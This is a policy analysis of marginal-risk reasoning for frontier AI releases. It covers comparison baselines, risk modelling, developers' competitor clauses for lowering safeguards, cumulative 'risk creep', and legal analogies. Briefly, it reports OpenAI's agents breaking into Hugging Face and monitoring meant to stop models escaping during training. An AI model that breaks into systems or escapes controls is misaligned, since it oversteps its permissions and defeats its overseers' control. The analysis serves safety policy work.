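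The grading may be biased on some tests, because the three AI models that marked the answers (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) were also among the twelve models in the comparison. If AI models tend to give higher marks to answers that resemble their own, these three would have marked the existing models too highly, and Beam would appear to add less than it does. The multiple-choice tests don't have this problem, because the evaluators marked them against a fixed answer key.

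### How soon a comparison expires

A comparison with other models can become outdated when new models are released. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, whose developer had promised to publish the weights at the end of the month. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A developer that tested its model against GLM-5.2 in early July and released it in September would have been using an outdated baseline.

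The same thing happened to OpenAI in 2025. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its outside tests of gpt-oss included only one of the three open-weight models in the study.

A simple calculation shows how quickly a margin can disappear. Suppose success on a hacking task rises by 2 percentage points a month for the best closed models, and open-weight models follow five months behind. A new closed model at the frontier then starts 10 points ahead of the best open-weight one. After *t* months, its lead is:

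2 × (5 − *t*)

If testing and approval take two months, the lead falls from 10 points to 6 by the day of release. After five months it is zero. Real progress is less regular, because open-weight models arrive one at a time and some make large jumps. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A finding that a model adds a great deal to the best open-weight model may be out of date within months. A finding that it adds almost nothing is more durable, because the open-weight model will remain available and newer ones can only raise the baseline. It could still become wrong if somebody found a better way to use the new model, or combined it with another that made both more useful. Neither finding is durable if the baseline is a closed model, because the developer can withdraw that model or repair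 its safeguards.

This problem affects trials with volunteers most. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the volunteers in the Massachusetts trial were still at work, and the results appeared six months after the last session. An eight-week trial alone takes up almost half of a four-month lag. A developer could use trials to establish what people can do without AI, which changes slowly, and repeat the cheaper side-by-side tests just before each release.

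### From scores to expected harm

If one model scores seven points more than another, a regulator still doesn't know how many additional attacks to expect. A quantitative risk model tries to fill this gap. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which comes from SaferAI, sets out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the danger well, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method.
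2. Express each scenario as four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate the factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence about AI that bears on the factors, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how much a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a range for the total harm.

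The experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor, discuss their reasons, and revise their answers. A computer then repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges and calculates the total harm. The spread of the results shows how uncertain that total is.

Because the published method's baseline leaves out AI, an analyst who wants the marginal risk of one new model needs another column for the AI already available:

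| Factor (invented example) | No AI | Existing AI | Existing AI and the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 2% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million | $72 million |

Existing AI has added $40 million a year, and the new model would add $12 million. The additional attempts alone account for $7.5 million of that (25 × 9 × 3% × $10 million is $67.5 million), and a test of the model's hacking ability would not reveal those attempts.

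These totals are very uncertain. If each of the four factors could independently be off by a factor of two in either direction, some of the errors would cancel, but the product could still be off by about a factor of four. The true value of the $60 million estimate could then be between $15 million and $240 million. An analyst who estimated the second and third columns separately could easily find that the new model reduced the damage.

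It is better to estimate the two columns together. The number of groups and the damage per success are the same in both, so mistakes about them don't affect the ratio between the totals, 72 to 60. The new model raises expected damage by 20% if the analyst is right about the changes in attempts and success, but the increase in dollars could be as little as $3 million or as much as $48 million. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident that one model adds more than another without knowing whether either adds an acceptable amount.

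If benchmark scores are the only evidence and the new model scores the same as an existing one, Step 5 will show no added risk. It will miss any effect of a lower price, weaker refusals or greater ease of use unless the analyst includes separate evidence for these. Step 5 also relies heavily on judgement, because hardly anybody has measured how benchmark scores translate into successful crimes. Trials can supply some of the missing numbers. The SaferAI paper cites an estimate by Luca Righetti, who also took part in the Massachusetts trial, of how much the risk of a deliberate epidemic would rise if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

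Because a risk model gives a number, later data can sometimes show that it was wrong. If it predicts that AI will multiply the damage from a certain kind of cyberattack by ten, and recorded damage hardly changes over the following years, analysts know they have to revise it. For biological weapons, the record is mostly an absence of attacks, which can show that an estimate is too high but not how much a particular AI model adds to the risk.

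## What developers' safety policies say about competitors' models

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety policies for their most advanced models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The companies use this comparison for two decisions: whether a model is hazardous, and whether to lower the safeguards on a model that is.

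Suppose a rival publishes a model without safeguards, and 29% of volunteers using it complete the laboratory step from the Heron example, compared with 30% using Heron and 10% using a search engine. A developer that considers the rival's model when deciding whether Heron is hazardous can conclude that Heron adds almost nothing and needs no special safeguards. A developer that considers it only when choosing safeguards must still call Heron hazardous, because Heron triples the success rate achieved with a search engine, but may argue that strong safeguards would achieve little. Heron could end up equally unprotected either way, but the second developer has admitted that the model is dangerous, and outsiders can ask it to justify the weaker safeguards.

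### Whether a model is hazardous

Meta's February 2025 policy has the strictest version of the first comparison. Its highest risk level, "critical", applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that model. If a model reaches that level and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company stops developing it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which collects passages from twelve companies' policies.

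If a small group can't make a certain chemical weapon with the internet alone but could with Meta's model, the model is critical under Meta's test. But if the group can also use another company's model that would help just as much, it would make the weapon without Meta's model, so Meta's model is no longer critical. If the other company applied the same test, its model wouldn't be critical either. Acme and Zenith could have used this excuse in Mowshowitz's example about SB 1047.

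The test does catch models that are dangerous only in combination. If the group needs one model for the design and another for production, removing either would prevent the attack, so both are critical.

Two parts of Meta's policy limit how far rivals' models can lower its risk ratings. A rival's model matters only if the group posing the threat could really use it, so Meta can't justify its own model by pointing to one with working safeguards. Meta's lower risk levels, "high" and "moderate", also depend on how much uplift a model gives, so a model that isn't uniquely enabling could still count as high risk. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the unique-enabling test in practice.

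Microsoft's policy, also from February 2025, is less absolute. It rates a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. For example, a model is rated "high" if it gives someone with a science degree meaningful uplift in making a known biological weapon. The rating depends partly on what the model adds to currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. If an open-weight model already gives that person the same help, Microsoft could lower the rating, but it also weighs other factors, such as safeguards and conditions in society. Because the policy refers to what is available "currently", each new open-weight model can raise the baseline.

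In its policy of the same month, Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". It uses this wording for both weapons and cyberattacks. The wording would allow Amazon to cite an open-weight model as an existing tool.

The other three companies have used baselines that a rival's release can't move, at least for some of their thresholds:

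- OpenAI asks whether a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.
- Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, as METR recorded it in December 2025, refers to the harm expected without generative AI.
- Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

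These three companies bring competitors in later, when they decide how well to protect a model.

### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, added a clause about competitors that the 2023 version lacked. The clause applies if another developer of frontier models develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as a terrorist attack with a known virus, while Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

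OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability, subject to three conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

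Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. The report fairly describes how far the clause in OpenAI's policy could reach, but it omits the conditions, which don't allow OpenAI simply to match the rival.

The trigger is oddly broad because it includes models that a rival has developed but not released. Attackers can't use such a model unless they steal it, so its existence is a poor reason to weaken safeguards against misuse. The first condition should prevent this if OpenAI applies it carefully.

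Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions before a release, when an internal group of company leaders advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' dangerous models. The framework doesn't specify whether a high baseline justifies weaker safeguards, since OpenAI's model would add less risk, or calls for stronger ones, since the total risk is already high. The clause's three conditions don't apply to this judgement, so a company that wanted to avoid a public announcement might prefer to rely on it instead of the clause.

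### Google DeepMind's comparison for security

A sentence in the second version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, made the company's adoption of its safety protocols partly dependent on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence from the third version, released in September 2025, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced as the company's most comprehensive approach yet.

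Google DeepMind's September text kept a narrower comparison, which let the company adjust the recommended security for a model's weights if the model's abilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The text also described some safeguards as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopted them. It did not require the company to confirm the facts rigorously, announce a change, or stay ahead of a rival. The company marked its announcement as updated on April 17, 2026, so this wording may have changed.

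Google DeepMind's clause resembles the exemption from the security rules in the European code of practice, but the code counts only weights that anyone can download. The clause could also include a closed model that the public can use through a website and whose weights are poorly guarded. Until someone steals those weights, a second poorly guarded model gives thieves another chance to get a model of this kind, though they will probably try the easier target first.

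### How Anthropic reversed its clause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The company would first have to consult the government.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause, which it kept until February 2026. The clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and its actions therefore posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would add little to the risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate,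 but it did not promise to remain safer than the other developer.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the clause | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Similar public models have weaker security |
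| Must it confirm the facts? | Yes, rigorously | Not stated | Not stated |
| Must it tell the public? | Yes, that it is changing its safeguards | Yes, about the overall level of risk | Not stated |
| Must it stay safer than the rival? | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Limit on added risk | No "meaningful" increase | Assumes that the increase is "small" | Assumes that higher security would add little |

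On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to specific safeguards at each level of capability, and to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The version effective July 8 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

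Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most for the more dangerous abilities. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. Its more demanding recommendation for the industry is that a developer make a strong argument that even a well-funded team would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects this to need security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND.

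Anthropic's policy now covers competitors in an appendix of conditional commitments. Anthropic intends to stay in line with the recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Under the old clause, Anthropic's stricter safeguards applied by default, and it needed a reason to lower them. Now the company's own plan applies by default, and evidence about competitors is a reason to go beyond it. As a result, if Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, it is now held only to its own plan instead of the stricter requirements.

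The reversal is less drastic in practice than it sounds. Anthropic was always free to revise its policy, and the old commitment already had an exception. The new plan also contains protections that don't depend on anyone else, including a promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 measures. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, though this doesn't commit it to pausing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable, although he would rather it admit this openly than silently break the old promises.

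### OpenAI after the summer of 2026

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but doesn't replace it. The new framework's rules for accepting risk contain no exception based on what competitors do. If the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards.

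In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The announcement came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking ability. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, so the rewrite was late by the company's own standard.

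OpenAI said on September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that a framework for its new practices was still in progress. By November 18 it had introduced stricter reviews and was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But it doesn't appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by then, so the April 2025 competitor clause was apparently still in force.

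No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have had to announce it, and its announcements that summer and autumn describe stronger safeguards. Anthropic did point to competitors' models to argue against the government's restriction of Fable 5, but it added a safeguard before the model returned. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Google DeepMind's September 2025 clause didn't require an announcement, so outsiders might not know if the company used it.

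However, a company can rewrite its policy instead of invoking a competitor clause. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer seemed to make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Competitor clauses rest on the same reasoning, but Anthropic used it to change its commitments before the conditions for invoking its old clause had arisen.

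### The case for lowering safeguards

The simplest argument for these clauses is that safeguards cost money and may prevent little harm. In the earlier example, model A is free to download, and model B adds 10 deaths a year to the 300 expected with A alone. Suppose B's developer could prevent those 10 deaths by spending $100 million a year on safeguards. If spending the same money on screening orders for synthetic DNA would prevent 50 deaths, requiring the safeguards instead would lead to 40 more deaths.

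Strong safeguards can even increase the harm if they drive users to a worse product. In the earlier example of two chatbots, a small one seriously harms 2 people per million users each year and a larger, safer one harms 0.2, for a total of 140 people. Suppose the safer chatbot's safeguards make it so slow and expensive that 50 million of its 200 million users switch to the small one, which then has 100 million. The total rises to:

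150 × 0.2 + 100 × 2 = 230 people a year

If the safer company could keep all its users by relaxing its safeguards slightly, so that it harmed 0.3 people per million, the total harmed would be only 160. This supports a small relaxation, but not matching the worse chatbot.

Anthropic argues more broadly that a developer's promise to keep strict standards even if others don't could leave the world less safe. It reasons that if the most careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

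The argument deserves to be taken seriously, but its strength depends largely on how costly safeguards are and how many users would leave. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives one of the few published estimates of what safeguards require. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the amount varied. The company also reported that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to its research.

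A rival that skipped these measures could move faster. But they mostly keep OpenAI's own models from escaping or attacking others during training and testing, and a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce that danger. The figure is therefore good evidence that safety can take substantial resources, but it comes from the kind of safeguard that a competitor's behavior least justifies relaxing.

Williams and colleagues suggest that safety can also help a company commercially, because customers, partners and talented staff may prefer a company they trust, and such a company will be better prepared for regulation. None of the six policies openly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for its clause. The clauses also don't require a company to spend the money it saves on other safety measures, such as DNA screening, although Anthropic promised in its old clause to invest heavily in lobbying.

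### Three things to verify

Williams and colleagues list three facts a company has to establish to use a competitor clause properly, and find that the companies' policies don't explain how to establish any of them.

The company has to determine that the rival's model is dangerous enough to have passed a capability threshold. This is difficult even for the company's own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, and the company knows less about a rival's.

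The cautious assumption about a rival's model is that it is not dangerous until there is good evidence that it is, which is the reverse of the cautious assumption about a developer's own model. When OpenAI can't rule out that its own model has passed a threshold, it sometimes treats the model as if it had, which leads to stronger safeguards. Treating a rival's model the same way would lead to weaker safeguards. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is consistent with this caution, but Anthropic's old clause was not, because it could apply to a rival merely on track to pass a threshold.

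Companies can't easily judge whether a competitor's model has weaker safeguards, partly because some safeguards are secret. Williams and colleagues point to a more basic problem, which is that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. A company that doesn't know whether its filters stop 80% or 95% of determined attackers can't tell whether a rival's filters are equivalent.

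The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of rivals, because one careless rival is enough to trigger a clause. Suppose a company watches ten well-protected rivals and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging each one to be dangerous and unprotected. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

To show that lowering safeguards would add little risk, a company has to define how much added risk is acceptable and work out which safeguards it could reduce, and by how far, without exceeding that amount. For misuse, the added risk also depends on whether attackers know about the competitor's model and can switch to it. OpenAI permits no "meaningful" increase in risk but doesn't quantify the term. If a change raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people from 1% to 1.1%, expected deaths would rise by 5 a year, and reasonable people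 could disagree about whether that increase is meaningful.

This vagueness extends beyond OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores cover written commitments, not conduct, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. But unless a company states its limit, outsiders can't tell whether lowering its safeguards has taken it past that limit.

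### When the least careful developer sets the standard

Even if companies could verify all this perfectly, Williams and colleagues worry that measuring risk against competitors would create a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for the rest. If one company abandoned its safeguards, several others could quickly lower theirs to stay competitive. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that such comparisons could let companies weaken their standards together. Standards could also decline more slowly, through many small changes that each look reasonable.

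The companies' choices can also affect each other through the first kind of comparison. Williams and colleagues note that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model below its critical level, which may favor weaker safeguards. Other companies could then cite Meta's model as a reason to weaken their own safeguards.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is the most direct reply to this worry, but its effect is limited. Suppose three companies have safeguards that stop 95%, 90% and 90% of dangerous requests, and the third cuts its figure to 40%. Under OpenAI's rule, the first two may drop to 50% and 45%, but not to 40%. The rule keeps them from lowering the industry's minimum, but it lets them fall almost to that level. If the third company then drops to 20%, they can lower theirs again.

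The rule might also help standards recover. Suppose the third company returns to 90%. The company at 45% now has the weakest safeguards, so it can no longer cite a worse rival and must restore its own. The company at 50% must then do the same. This works only if staying more protective is a continuing duty, as the word "keep" in OpenAI's clause suggests. If a company only has to pass the test when it weakens its safeguards, it could leave them weak even after the rival it cited has improved.

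Public acknowledgement gives critics, customers and governments a chance to object. It can also harm the company, which is presumably part of its purpose. Williams and colleagues note that weakening a safeguard could damage public trust and increase legal liability, because a company that once protected against a danger would find it hard to claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. These risks may be one reason that no developer appears to have used a clause that allows weaker safeguards.

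An announcement could also do harm. If OpenAI declared that a named rival had released, without adequate safeguards, a model able to help with biological weapons, attackers who had never considered that model would learn that it could help them. The announcement might also encourage other developers to lower their safeguards. A company could reduce the first danger by giving the details to a government or an outside auditor and telling the public only that it had made the change. That would satisfy the requirement to acknowledge the change, but would make it harder for the public to check the reasons.

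The main weakness of all these conditions is that each company judges for itself whether it has met them. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Nobody outside the company has to agree that the rival is dangerous or that the added risk is small.

Anthropic's rewritten policy includes some protections that the company plans to keep even if every competitor weakens its own. But the company can revise that plan, and it issued five versions of the new policy between February and July 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is adequate.

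The law limits what a company can do with a competitor clause. Under SB 53, a large developer in California must follow the framework it has published, so OpenAI would still have to meet the rules in its Frontier Governance Framework if it invoked the competitor clause in its other policy. However, OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable risk under those rules and can change the rules. In Europe, the code of practice lets a company compare its model with open-weight models when deciding how well to guard its weights, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may cite a competitor to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

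## How small increments add up, and who answers for the total

Alaga and Chen warn in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that models can pass one at a time while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this effect "risk creep". Williams and colleagues compare it to the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up, because each company can reasonably think that its own contribution is small.

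### Ten releases that all pass

Let R₀ be the expected harm per year before any model comes out, R₁ the expected harm after the first release, and so on up to R₁₀. The marginal risk of each release is the difference between one figure and the figure before it. Adding up all ten differences gives:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀

When the ten margins are added, every figure except R₀ and R₁₀ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, leaving the whole rise in risk, R₁₀ − R₀. The problem is that people limit each margin separately. If each release may add as much as L, ten releases may add 10L and a hundred may add 100L.

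In the earlier example of an attack that causes 100 expected deaths a year without AI, suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the attack's chance of success by a quarter of a percentage point. Suppose also that a rule forbids any release that adds more than 30 deaths a year, and that the public would accept at most 100 additional deaths a year from AI in total.

| Models released (invented example) | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Added by the latest release | Added by all releases |
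|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 | | |
| 1 | 1.25% | 125 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 2% | 200 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.25% | 225 | 25 | 125 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 350 | 25 | 250 |

Suppose a rule judges each new AI model only by the harm it adds to what existing models make possible, and it allows a release that adds 25 deaths. If five such models are released in turn, the fifth takes the total past what the public would accept, but the rule still allows it because it adds no more deaths than the first.

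A limit expressed as a percentage is worse, because the allowance grows with the risk. If expected deaths start at 100 and each release may raise them by 10%, the first release may add 10 and the twentieth may add 61, bringing the total to 673. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of this kind of exponential growth if developers use existing models as their baseline.

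The steps can also be too small to measure. Suppose ten successive models each raise volunteers' success rate on a laboratory task by 2 percentage points, from 10% at the start to 30% at the end. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial needs about 6,500 people per group to distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 22%, but only 59 per group to distinguish 10% from 30%. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it will hardly ever detect a difference. A trial of modest size that compared the tenth model with no AI would probably detect the total increase.

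### Smaller steps and more developers

Krueger, the machine learning professor who testified to Canada's House of Commons, extends the argument in his newsletter, The Real AI, in the post about an imaginary biological laboratory with poor security. He points out that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each release without slowing down, by taking smaller steps. In the table, a single release that raised the chance of success from 1% to 3.5% would add 250 deaths a year and fail the test. If the developer splits the same advance into ten versions, all ten pass, and attackers end up with the same help.

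There is a good case for small steps, because they give defenders time to adapt and an early version may reveal a danger before a stronger one comes out. But those benefits depend on somebody tracking the total and being ready to stop the releases. Otherwise, small steps may only make the harm happen sooner. If the developer released one version at the start of each month instead of holding everything back until the tenth month, the earlier versions would cause about 94 deaths before the tenth came out.

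Krueger considers limiting how fast a developer may add risk, which would remove the advantage of splitting a release. An allowance of 100 deaths a year would be the same whether the developer used it in one release or in ten. He says he has not seen anybody propose this, and he points out a further problem with it, that the allowance applies to each developer separately. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. At that rate the total more than triples in a year, whereas one company adding 1% a month would raise it by about 13%.

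This multiplication assumes that each company's increase comes on top of the others'. If ten companies publish nearly identical models in the same month, attackers gain little more than they would from one. Parallel releases can also add more than the sum of what the companies report. In the earlier example of a two-step attack, model A helped with design and model C with production. If both developers run their tests before either model is out, each will report that its model adds 200 deaths a year, but the two models together will add 800 once both are available.

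Adding up the deaths attributed to each model gives the right total only if each model's baseline includes every earlier release. It fails when the figures are measured against a pre-AI baseline. If models A and B would each add 200 deaths compared with no AI, but only 210 together because they are substitutes, adding their figures gives 400. A regulator who wants the total has to estimate the effect of all the models together rather than add up the figures developers publish.

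### The third reckless developer

Krueger also argued that marginal risk can't be much smaller than total risk, because there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share should be between a tenth and a third of the total. He doubted that dividing an unacceptable chance of human extinction by such a small number would make it acceptable.

A commenter on the post replied with an example in which the last developer's addition is far smaller than that. Three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI system capable of killing everyone. Whichever developer gets there first has a 10% chance of having made its system safe, in which case that system prevents the others from doing harm. With *n* developers, the chance of catastrophe is:

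(1 − 0.2^*n*) × 0.9

| Developers | Chance that at least one builds such a system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

A third of the total would be 29.76 points, but the third developer adds only 2.88, and most of the danger comes from the first. Krueger agreed that his estimate had been too simple and added a footnote to the post. The footnote gives two reasons why the last developer may add less than an equal share. If one AI system is enough to kill everyone, a second adds nothing, and developers who use similar technology may all succeed or all fail together. It also gives a reason why the last developer may add more, which is that more developers mean more competition, and this may encourage each to take greater risks.

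The commenter's arithmetic is right. If two reckless developers will carry on whatever the third does, the third can reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 2.88 points if it stops. That looks small compared with 89.28 only because the risk is already so high without the third developer. With about eight billion people alive, a 2.88-point increase in the chance that everyone dies adds roughly 230 million expected deaths.

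The arithmetic also doesn't justify the third developer in going ahead. Each of the other two can make the same calculation, and if all three accept it, the chance of catastrophe stays at 89.28%, when it would be zero if they all stopped. The commenter recognized that the calculation ignores possible coordination, and a further remark in the discussion was that coordination might be easier than it looks. Nobody would want to be the only developer running a 72% risk of killing everyone, themselves included, so an agreement to stop might need little enforcement as long as each developer trusted the others to keep it. But the developers would have to believe the 72% figure, and one that put its own risk at 2% would have much more reason to break the agreement.

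Whether the other developers will carry on is often an open question, but people making the argument can treat it as settled. *EAs forgot what marginal means*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their time and money), complains that members of the movement call certain futures inevitable and then work out what difference they can make within them. It doesn't object to speculation, but it says this isn't thinking at the margin. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies that include their rivals' expected models in a baseline may make each other reckless.

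Another reader of Krueger's post objected that developers don't defend their work by saying they add little risk. They believe that their taking part makes a good outcome more likely. The commenter's model shows how easily this can come out true. Suppose that the third developer has a 20% chance of making its system safe, instead of 10%, and that each of the three is equally likely to finish first. The chance of catastrophe is then:

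0.992 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 86.0%

This is slightly below the 86.4% with only two developers, so the newcomer has made the world a little safer. But the conclusion depends on the newcomer's opinion of its own abilities, and it fails if one more competitor makes the others hurry. Krueger answered that he was criticizing how marginal risk had become an established concept used to justify unacceptable risks, not any particular person's reasons for working on AI.

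### Harms that would have happened anyway

Courts have long heard defendants argue that their conduct made no difference. Negligence law usually tests causation with the "but-for" test, under which a defendant caused an injury only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is a marginal comparison against a baseline in which everyone else acts as they actually did.

Williams and colleagues give an example in which the test fails. Over his career, a man works for five asbestos mining companies. None of them protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully say that he would have become ill without its contribution, since four of the five would have had to protect him to keep him healthy. If the test were applied strictly, he could recover no damages, although the companies together made him ill. Williams and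 colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable, and they think the same could happen to AI companies when several models contribute to harming one person, for instance by producing sexual images of her.

The best-known British case is *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, which the House of Lords decided in 2002. The victims had breathed in asbestos while working for more than one employer and had developed mesothelioma. Doctors could not determine which employer's asbestos was responsible, so nobody could prove that any one employer had caused the disease. The court held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make an employer liable. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the same court limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma within months, so a victim could again claim full damages from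 any one of the responsible employers.

These cases help a critic of marginal risk less than they seem to. In *Fairchild* the difficulty was a lack of evidence, since one employer's asbestos might have caused the whole illness. In the example of the five mines, everybody knows the facts, and they show that no single company was necessary. An attack that uses AI could differ from both:

- The attacker used model B but could have used A. This resembles a gunman who shoots a man while a second gunman waits around the corner. The first is still the killer, even though the victim would have died anyway.
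- The attacker used both models, and either would have been enough. This is the case of the five mines.
- Nobody can establish which model the attacker used. This is closest to *Fairchild*.
- The attacker needed both models. Each then passes the but-for test, and the problem doesn't arise.

The availability of A is a poor defense for B's developer in all four. But a developer is further from the harm than a mine owner, because a criminal chooses to carry out the attack. A court would have to decide whether that choice relieves the developer of responsibility, and the asbestos cases don't settle this.

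Philosophers have asked whether such conduct is wrong, regardless of whether it is legal. Jonathan Glover's paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) describes 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each leaves one person hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers are just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover answers that if it takes 100 such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act is responsible for a hundredth of it.

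In the table of ten releases, each model adds 25 deaths, so each one clearly does harm. Glover's principle matters more when the steps are too small for any test to detect, as in the example of a laboratory task that gets easier by 2 points at a time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises developers to identify at least the "substantial" increases in marginal risk, meaning those that are more than detectable. That is practical advice for one release, but a developer who ignored all smaller increases would be making the bandits' excuse that each harm was too small to notice.

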